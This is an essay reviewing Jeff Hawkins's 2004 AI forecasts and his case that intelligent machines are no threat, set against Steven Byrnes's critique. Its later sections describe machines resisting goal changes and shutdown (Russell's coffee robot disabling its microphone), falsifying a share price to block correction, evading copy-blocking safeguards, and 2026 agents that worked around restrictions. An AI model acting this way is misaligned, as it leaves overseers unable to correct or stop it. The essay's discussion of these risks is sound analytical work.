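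He was more tentative about proteins, suggesting that a superintelligent machine with specially designed senses "might be able" to work out a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It had learned from known structures and from comparing related proteins in different species. AlphaFold is neither superintelligent nor general, so Hawkins had overestimated how much intelligence the problem required. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2024, had trained as a neuroscientist. The Register reported that he mentioned Hawkins's HTM in a 2010 talk about promising routes to general AI.

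### Conversation

Hawkins's least accurate forecast was about conversation. He did not believe engineers would build machines that interact with people in humanlike ways, but the most widely used AI systems are now chatbots. He thought a machine could pass the Turing Test only if it had most of the experiences and emotions of a real person and lived a humanlike life.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the test with 284 people. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and uses slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona, they chose it 36 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot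 from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, which shows that they were not just guessing.

Hawkins had meant conversation "on all matters", which is harder than five minutes of chat, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the games. Still, his argument implies that questions about human experiences should expose a machine, but these were among the least effective questions, and saying something strange worked better. Jones and Bergen think the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is rather than how intelligent it is, which is close to Hawkins's complaint.

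### Mathematics and physics before robots

Hawkins got a more surprising forecast right. He wrote that robots like C-3PO in Star Wars would "remain fictional for a very long time". He argued that motors, batteries and robot arms improve slowly, and that a robot butler would cost more than a human one and be less helpful. He also thought machines might learn to think in the many-dimensional spaces of mathematics and string theory as easily as people think in three dimensions. Together, these forecasts imply that machines would surpass people in some of the most abstract sciences before anyone had a practical humanlike robot.

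AI has made the advances in mathematics that the book forecast. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents, which are language models with access to tools, have solved important open problems. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions and carries a million-dollar prize. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

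In physics, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from current research, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run code, for an average of under three dollars each. Without the internet, it got 46 right. One problem required adapting a string theorist's kind of calculation from five-dimensional to four-dimensional spacetime, then solving the new equations numerically. Twenty months earlier, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that their research-level problems were "mostly unsolved". Hawkins had also predicted this pattern, writing that progress would seem slow at first and then take off.

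Chandra and colleagues think some models may already exceed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. But the problems they used require applying known techniques to new cases, and physicists must also construct theories and decide which questions to ask. As of October 2026, Chandra's team knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by agents working alone. *PHYRD* (2026) is a set of 106 problems about deriving published results and analysing them under changed conditions. The remaining failures on it involved theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

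The agents also work differently from the machines Hawkins had in mind. They use text and computer code rather than special senses for higher dimensions. He thought a machine for discovering proofs would have to go on learning from experience, but language models normally keep the same weights while they work and add what they find to their input. He expected machines to think a million times faster than people, but the agents write only perhaps tens of times faster than a person speaks.

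Humanoid robots are still well behind. In late 2025 most working humanoids were moving boxes or parts in factories and warehouses, often in trials. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. The company planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. The price is lower than one would expect from Hawkins's argument, since a full-time housekeeper costs more than that each year. The need for remote operators supports his doubts about how useful such a robot would be.

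### Copies and companies

Hawkins expected people to copy and trade the trained memories of intelligent machines like software, and to combine a visual system trained by one person with a hearing system trained by another without retraining everything. This has happened almost as he described, with network weights in place of cortical memories. Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, passed one million models in 2024. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues enabled a language model to process images by attaching an existing image network to it. They trained a small connecting layer first and then adjusted the language model, which took far less work than training either network from scratch.

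Hawkins's forecasts about the industry had a deadline of 2014. By then AI was one of the hottest areas of technology, as he had hoped. Google had hired Hinton and bought DeepMind, and Facebook had hired the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Of the "Intels and Microsofts" he predicted, DeepMind was founded in 2010, before the deadline, and OpenAI in December 2015, slightly after it. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the industry now invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year. However, Hawkins had predicted an industry built on hierarchical memories. Besides Numenta, the company closest to that description was Vicarious, whose co-founder Dileep George still considered *On Intelligence* "largely right" in 2014. Vicarious had raised $40 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and in 2022 a robotics subsidiary of Google's parent company bought it.

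| Forecast in 2004 | Did it happen? | By his method? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that follows ordinary speech | Yes | No |
| Machines that describe what they see | Yes | No |
| Cars that drive safely on all roads | Partly: only in prepared areas | No |
| Learning machines that predict weather better than existing methods | Yes, on most measures | No, though GraphCast also learns by predicting what comes next |
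| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Yes, for most single proteins | No |
| No machine passes the Turing Test without a humanlike life | No: GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version | Does not depend on method |
| Machines surpass people in mathematics and physics | Largely: open problems and calculations, but not new physical theories | No |
| Humanlike robots remain impractical for a very long time | Yes, so far | Does not depend on method |
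| People copy, trade and combine trained memories | Yes | No |
| A major new industry starts by 2014 | Yes, though OpenAI came a year late | No |

### The memory estimate

Hawkins estimated that a brain-like machine would need 8 trillion bytes of memory for 32 trillion synapses, or eighty hard drives of 2004. That estimate has held up fairly well. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K2 Thinking. There are about a trillion of them, most stored in 4 bits each, and they take up roughly 600 billion bytes, about a thirteenth of Hawkins's figure.

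The comparison is loose because a transformer uses the same weights for every word it reads, while a synapse serves only one pair of cells. Kimi also uses only about 32 billion of its weights for any one piece of text. The figure for the brain is just as uncertain, and Hawkins called his numbers "rough guesses". In 2003 Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated that the neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues calculated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that each could store about 4.7 bits. Together these numbers give 88 trillion bytes, eleven times Hawkins's estimate. He was right that memory would not be the obstacle. He was also broadly right about wiring, because computer chips send the values of many connections along the same wires, much as he had proposed.

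### "The statistics of text"

Hawkins remained unconvinced that the machines were intelligent. In *AI will not destroy humanity*, an interview with Sima about ChatGPT, he said that chatbots "only know the statistics of text". He argued that people learn by moving about, touching things and seeing what happens, while a chatbot can only play back text based on what humans have written. He said it would "forever be limited" unless it could move and interact with the world. He attributed the recent progress mostly to larger datasets, and expected people to get used to chatbots as they had to calculators.

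Some leading deep learning researchers share part of this view. Hawkins co-wrote *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) with 26 others, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which artificial animals would have to match real ones' skill at dealing with their surroundings.

It is harder to reconcile with Hawkins's 2004 claim that intelligence "is measured by the predictive ability of a hierarchical memory". Developers train language models to predict text and measure that ability in bits. The models also predict both the next characters and the next events in a story, as Hawkins had asked of Searle's Chinese Room. He could reply that they lack the right kind of memory, but then prediction alone would no longer be the measure of intelligence.

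Hawkins has a better reply in his newer theory, which holds that understanding requires a model of the world and that text alone cannot supply one. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small version of this claim. They trained a network of the same type as a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the activity inside the network. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. This shows that a network can learn a model of something from a record of events alone. But an Othello board has only 64 squares and exact rules, so the experiment does not show that a chatbot has a good model of an everyday place such as a kitchen.

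The claim that chatbots only play back human text has held up less well. The physics problems that Chandra and colleagues set had no published answers, as far as they knew, and nobody had written down a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for a model to repeat. Memory does help the agents. They did nearly as well without the internet, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature, as a good physicist has. They also interact with a computer by writing a program, running it, seeing the result and trying again. In 2004 Hawkins accepted that an intelligent machine could live in a virtual world and have senses nothing like ours.

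Hawkins still has a point about how efficiently people learn. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. People also retain what they learn from one day to the next, while a language model with fixed weights has to retrieve it from saved notes. The weakness of household robots suggests that skill with text does not readily lead to skill with physical objects. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, raises the possibility that neuroscience will still reveal something useful to AI in the long term.

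In a November 2024 essay quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2024), Hawkins wrote that brains work on "completely different principles" from deep learning. He predicted that an approach based on those principles would replace deep learning as the central technology of AI, but two years later deep learning still held that place.

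## Hawkins's case that intelligent machines are not a threat, 2004 to 2026

Hawkins predicts that machines modelled on the brain will eventually replace deep learning, and Life with Machines' *AI Isn’t Intelligent* reports that he expects them to surpass human intelligence in the end. He argues that they would still not be a threat, because they would have no motives of their own.

### The argument of 2004

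*On Intelligence* starts with earlier fears of technology. People once found electricity and steam engines sinister, and later told stories about computers that woke up and turned on their owners. Hawkins thought a home computer was no more likely to become sentient than a cash register. He compared technologies by how much harm a single accident or misuse could do. He ranked nuclear energy as the most dangerous, cars and aircraft as less dangerous, and telephones as almost wholly beneficial. He expected intelligent machines to be "one of the least dangerous, most beneficial technologies we have ever developed".

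Hawkins's main reason is that intelligence is separate from drives. In his theory, the neocortex produces intelligence, while fear, paranoia and desire come from the old brain. A machine that copies only the neocortex would therefore not resent working for people or want wealth and power, and it would have emotions only if its designers went to great trouble to add them. In his view, people who expect a clever machine to seize power are thinking of clever humans who did, but those humans were driven by the old brain.

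Other people who doubt that AI is dangerous share this premise. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists among the common objections the claim that drives for self-preservation and control don't appear unless someone programs them in. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who later wrote a paper with Hawkins, made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019.

In a separate argument, Hawkins responded to Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who feared that intelligent robots might escape human control and swarm over the Earth. Hawkins replied that bacteria copy themselves without being intelligent, and that brains are intelligent but cannot copy themselves, so a machine with one ability need not have the other. This is a good argument about robots, which need factories, but it is weaker for software. Hawkins expected people to copy trained memories from one machine to another,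 and a program stored as a file needs only access to a second computer to copy itself.

He also said intelligent machines would not give dangerous power to small groups or malicious people. The machines "will only be tools", he wrote, with no special ability to destroy property or manipulate people. But he warned against relying on the machines too much, and against putting one computer in charge of the world's nuclear weapons. He thought society might someday have to restrict what people do with intelligent machines, but that this was a long way off.

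That answer about misuse is the weakest part of the 2004 case. People can use a tool with no motives for their own purposes, good or bad, and Hawkins was promising tools that would think a million times faster than people.

The argument about drives also has a gap. The science writer Michael Shermer had argued that computers lack the emotions that make humans dangerous. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later survey with the same title, quotes a reply to him that a heat-seeking missile feels no aggression but still steers towards its target. Leaving out the old brain would remove spite and ambition as reasons for harming people, but a machine pursuing a goal could still harm people who were in the way. Hawkins's argument therefore depends heavily on whether his machines would have goals, and he said little about that in 2004.

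### The Recode essay

In his December 2014 talk, Hawkins promised to finish reverse-engineering the cortex within five years. He also said that AI was not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate was, according to Jurvetson's posted summary. That autumn and winter, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking both warned publicly that AI might threaten humanity's existence. On 2 March 2015 the technology site Recode published Hawkins's essay "The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us". He wrote that machine intelligence was no more of a threat to humanity than computers were, and that the knowledge and tools it produced would extend our time on the planet.

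In 2004 Hawkins had argued that intelligent machines would not copy themselves. In the essay, as quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, he considered what would happen if one did. He wrote that a machine replicating through a computer network "could cause great harm" but could not kill everyone, because people can always turn a network off, "even if painful". He also thought people would have time to change direction if a new threat appeared, because even a machine cleverer than any human would have to go through a "difficult and slow discovery process", as humans do.

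Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that turning such a machine off would probably be impossible, because it could copy itself and hide its intentions so that nobody knew when to act. They point out that computer viruses, which they regard as malicious AI of very low ability, already show why "just turn it off" may not work. The comparison is fair. The Conficker worm of 2008, which had no intelligence, was still infecting computers ten years later. This doesn't refute Hawkins's claim that the harm would stop short of extinction, but it suggests that he made the remedy sound too easy, since hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same networks.

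### The map and its safeguards

Hawkins returned to the subject in his second book, *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which also presents his later theory of the cortex. He complains that people who worry about AI argue "without any understanding of what intelligence is". He compares the neocortex to a map. A map can show a trader or an invading army the way to a town, but "a map has no motivations on its own".

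He has changed his position in one important respect, though. He now says that useful machines need goals, since nobody would want to send robot builders to Mars and find them "lying around in the sunlight all day". He explains goals with an imagined conversation inside the brain, in which the old brain is hungry and the neocortex reports two places that had food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex attaches no value to either place. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop the plan of crossing the field. Designers of a machine would have to supply something to do the old brain's job.

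Hawkins expects them to add safeguards as well. His own car responds to the pedals until it detects an obstacle, then brakes regardless of what the driver does. He likens this to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first two laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people and must otherwise obey them.

He also rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever cleverer machines until they leave people far behind. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he had already argued that a computer able to design faster computers would speed up progress for a while, but that progress would end at the same physical limits. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) counted him among the critics of the "singularity", the moment at which such runaway growth would begin. In *A Thousand Brains*, his main argument against an intelligence explosion is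 that intelligence depends on knowledge. A new machine with a larger and faster brain would know nothing at first, and much of what it needed to learn would require experiments, which take time however fast it thinks.

This argument is strong for biology or engineering, where someone has to grow the cells or build the bridge, but it is weaker where a computer can check its own answers. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and within three days it surpassed the program that had beaten one of the world's best players. Mathematics and programming don't need a laboratory either. If people can copy a trained memory, as Hawkins predicted, only the first machine has to learn slowly.

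The danger Hawkins discusses most closely is goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues a goal different from what its makers or users want. He compares it to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He says the threat depends on "two improbabilities". One is that a machine would accept its first request and ignore all later ones. He argues that designers have to go out of their way to give a machine motives, and asks why they would choose ones that make it behave like this. The other is that the machine could command enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it, which would mean controlling most of the world's communications, production and transport.

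Hawkins considers whether a machine in charge of nuclear weapons might use blackmail. He replies that people pose the same danger, which is why it takes more than one person to launch a missile and why nobody controls the entire internet.

### Bad cars and distant heirs

Hawkins defended these views on the writer Sam Harris's podcast in July 2021. *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris, 2021) lists "bad outcomes vs existential risk" among the episode's topics. According to Datadoodle's *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was going on inside them, which would create countless ways to stumble into danger despite everyone's best efforts. Hawkins agreed that there was a risk but denied that it was existential, saying that machines would get only the brain that people gave them. "We could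 put some bad things in computers," he said, just as people could make bad cars, "but we don't do that."

Datadoodle objected that this relies on cultural norms, which can collapse. The comparison with cars also misses Harris's point about accidents. Carmakers make bad cars, usually without meaning to, and often find out from crashes. Hawkins told Harris that he thinks about the danger a lot and doesn't want "to do something stupid". He still maintained that people who fear extinction confuse a smart computer with a human being.

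By 2021 he had moved from his flat "no" of 2004 to granting that people could build harmful machines, but he saw more danger in people themselves. Another chapter of *A Thousand Brains* covers the existential risks of human intelligence, which he traces to false beliefs and to the short-sighted drives of the old brain. He recommends that people learn to use the neocortex to thwart them. The title of his interview with Sima, *AI will not destroy humanity*, shows that ChatGPT did not change his mind about machines.

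Hawkins has even suggested that intelligent machines could usefully outlast humanity. In the last part of the 2021 book, he argues that human knowledge is more worth preserving than human genes, and that machines could carry it to places where people cannot live. He returned to the idea of machines preserving knowledge after humans are gone in an interview on the podcast The Trajectory. Such machines would be far more than "only tools", because a machine that looked after a civilisation's knowledge for thousands of years, with nobody left to instruct it, would need lasting goals and some concern for its own survival.

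### Byrnes on the part that judges

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who proposed a different division of the brain, reviewed *A Thousand Brains* soon after it came out. His criticism carries particular weight because he accepts most of Hawkins's premises, including that the neocortex runs a general learning algorithm, that engineers might copy it within decades, and that goals are separate from intelligence. But he thinks a machine built this way could cause human extinction unless researchers first solve a problem that Hawkins passes over.

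Byrnes models the conversation about the tigers as a machine with two parts. An artificial neocortex proposes plans, and a second part, which he calls the Judge, marks them as good or bad. If the Judge were itself an intelligent learner that understood the world, it would need motives of its own, and the designers who have to write it would face the same problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes that the Judge will be a fairly simple program. He says that nobody knows what the program should contain to make the machine want to build a settlement on Mars.

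The Judge also has to approve intermediate steps. Suppose the settlement needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that has run out. The neocortex must now look for a lubricant, but the Judge has no concept of one. Byrnes's solution is for the Judge to work backwards from the settlement, which it already treats as good. When the neocortex proposes a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a settlement, the Judge records the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as probably good too, and it does the same for each step down to the lubricant. Byrnes believes the human brain does something similar.

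Things can go wrong in two places. First, the designers may give the Judge a rule that only approximates what they want, which AI safety researchers call outer misalignment. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and whose Judge rewards only a higher share price. At first the machine makes good business decisions. As it learns more, it finds that it could falsify the price and prevent anyone from correcting it, and its Judge rewards that too.

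In inner misalignment, the values recorded along the way come to differ from what the Judge would conclude if it saw the results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose old brain supplied his motives and whose neocortex now makes plans to thwart it. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can recommend thwarting the old brain and yet see no danger in putting similar motivation systems into machines.

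### The coffee robot

Byrnes then disputes Hawkins's first improbability with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Its owner walks over to tell it to fetch tea instead, and the robot sees her coming. Suppose the Judge scores each plan by the chance that coffee will arrive. If the robot listens, its goal will change to tea, so the chance of coffee is close to zero. If it switches off its microphone, the chance might be 95 per cent. Its goal is still coffee when it chooses, so it switches off the microphone.

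This robot ignores later requests because obeying them would defeat the goal it already has, even though nobody designed it to ignore them. Machines with many other goals would also have reason to resist new goals or being switched off, since a machine can achieve most things more reliably if it keeps running and keeps its goal. Making copies of itself or acquiring resources would often help too. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Byrnes credits the idea to Steve Omohundro. It undermines the 2004 claim that machines will lack a drive for self-preservation unless someone builds it in, because a machine with no old brain to make it fear death can still preserve itself as a means to its goal.

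An obvious fix is to give the robot a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise. Byrnes agrees that designers should do that, but he worries that the method of installing goals may be gradual and imprecise, so that even careful people sometimes end up with a goal that is close to what they intended but still dangerous.

Byrnes makes a similar objection to Hawkins's safeguards. An engineer might add a module that detects and blocks any copying of a machine's code. Byrnes would include such a module, which could prevent accidents while the machine was still learning. But an automatic brake works because a car has no motive to defeat it, whereas a machine that wanted to copy itself would look for a way around the module and would be much cleverer than the module. The engineers would need either a barrier that no intelligence could break or a machine that wanted the barrier to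 stay in place. The second option leads back to the problem of installing motives.

### How Hawkins could answer

Hawkins could return to his 2004 position and build only the map. People would ask it questions and carry out the plans themselves, so it would need no Judge. Byrnes was once enthusiastic about this idea but came to doubt that it was as safe as he had thought. He also expects people to want robots that do the work, and thinks they are unlikely to agree to do without them. Finally, he doubts that a machine without rewards could be very capable. Solving a hard problem involves choosing what to think about next and abandoning lines of thought that lead nowhere, and he thinks people learn to do this because some thoughts are rewarding. Byrnes does not claim to have proved this last point, and the two men's disagreement depends heavily on it. If a map alone could do advanced science,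 Hawkins's original argument would be much stronger.

He could also reply that designers can make a machine want to be stopped. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in 2016 how this might work. Suppose a robot is unsure whether its plan would be worth 10 to its owner or −6, and thinks the two equally likely. If it goes ahead without asking, it can expect an average of 2. If it lets the owner decide, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, for an average of 5:

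½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what its owner wants, and shrinks if she often makes mistakes. The result proves that a goal does not always give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. It does not solve Byrnes's problem, because someone still has to write a Judge whose goal is whatever the owner wants, and that is far harder to specify than coffee.

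One reader of the review suggested training a neural network to serve as the Judge, so that it could recognise complicated patterns without having motives. Byrnes was open to this but asked what examples it would learn from and how reliable it would be in unfamiliar situations. He also takes seriously the idea of copying human social instincts, with more sympathy and no jealousy, but nobody yet knows how to write those instincts as code either.

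Hawkins is more convincing about the second improbability than the first. A machine would need enormous resources to kill everyone, and Byrnes's story about the company describes a possible way to get them without showing that it is likely. But a machine connected to the internet would not need to control the world's industry from the start, because it could earn money and pay people to do things for it. It could also do great damage without causing extinction. Byrnes does not say that disaster is certain, but he does say that Hawkins treats an open problem as solved.

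### The incidents of 2026

By 2026 companies were running AI agents that pursued goals over long tasks, and some of the agents misbehaved in ways that are relevant to this dispute. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had misbehaved in one of the institute's own tests.

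Such incidents count against Hawkins's claim that machines acquire motives only when designers deliberately add them. Anthropic did not intend to build agents that push past restrictions. A plausible explanation is that rewarding agents for finishing tasks during training also strengthens their tendency to keep going when something blocks them. That tendency is still far from the ambition and fear that Hawkins attributes to the old brain.

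The agents were language models, so the incidents do not directly test a machine built on cortical principles. A language model learns from text written by people, who are usually pursuing goals, and further training then adjusts the same weights that hold its knowledge. Hawkins wants to separate a machine's model of the world from the source of its goals, and in the essay that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes he insists that the differences between brains and deep learning "matter". This separation might make a machine's motives easier to inspect, but it would not remove the difficulty Byrnes describes, because his Judge also learns from experience which steps to approve. In its published tests, Monty's goals concerned only where to look or move next to recognise an object, and nobody has yet given a cortical machine a goal ambitious enough to show whether Hawkins or Byrnes is right.
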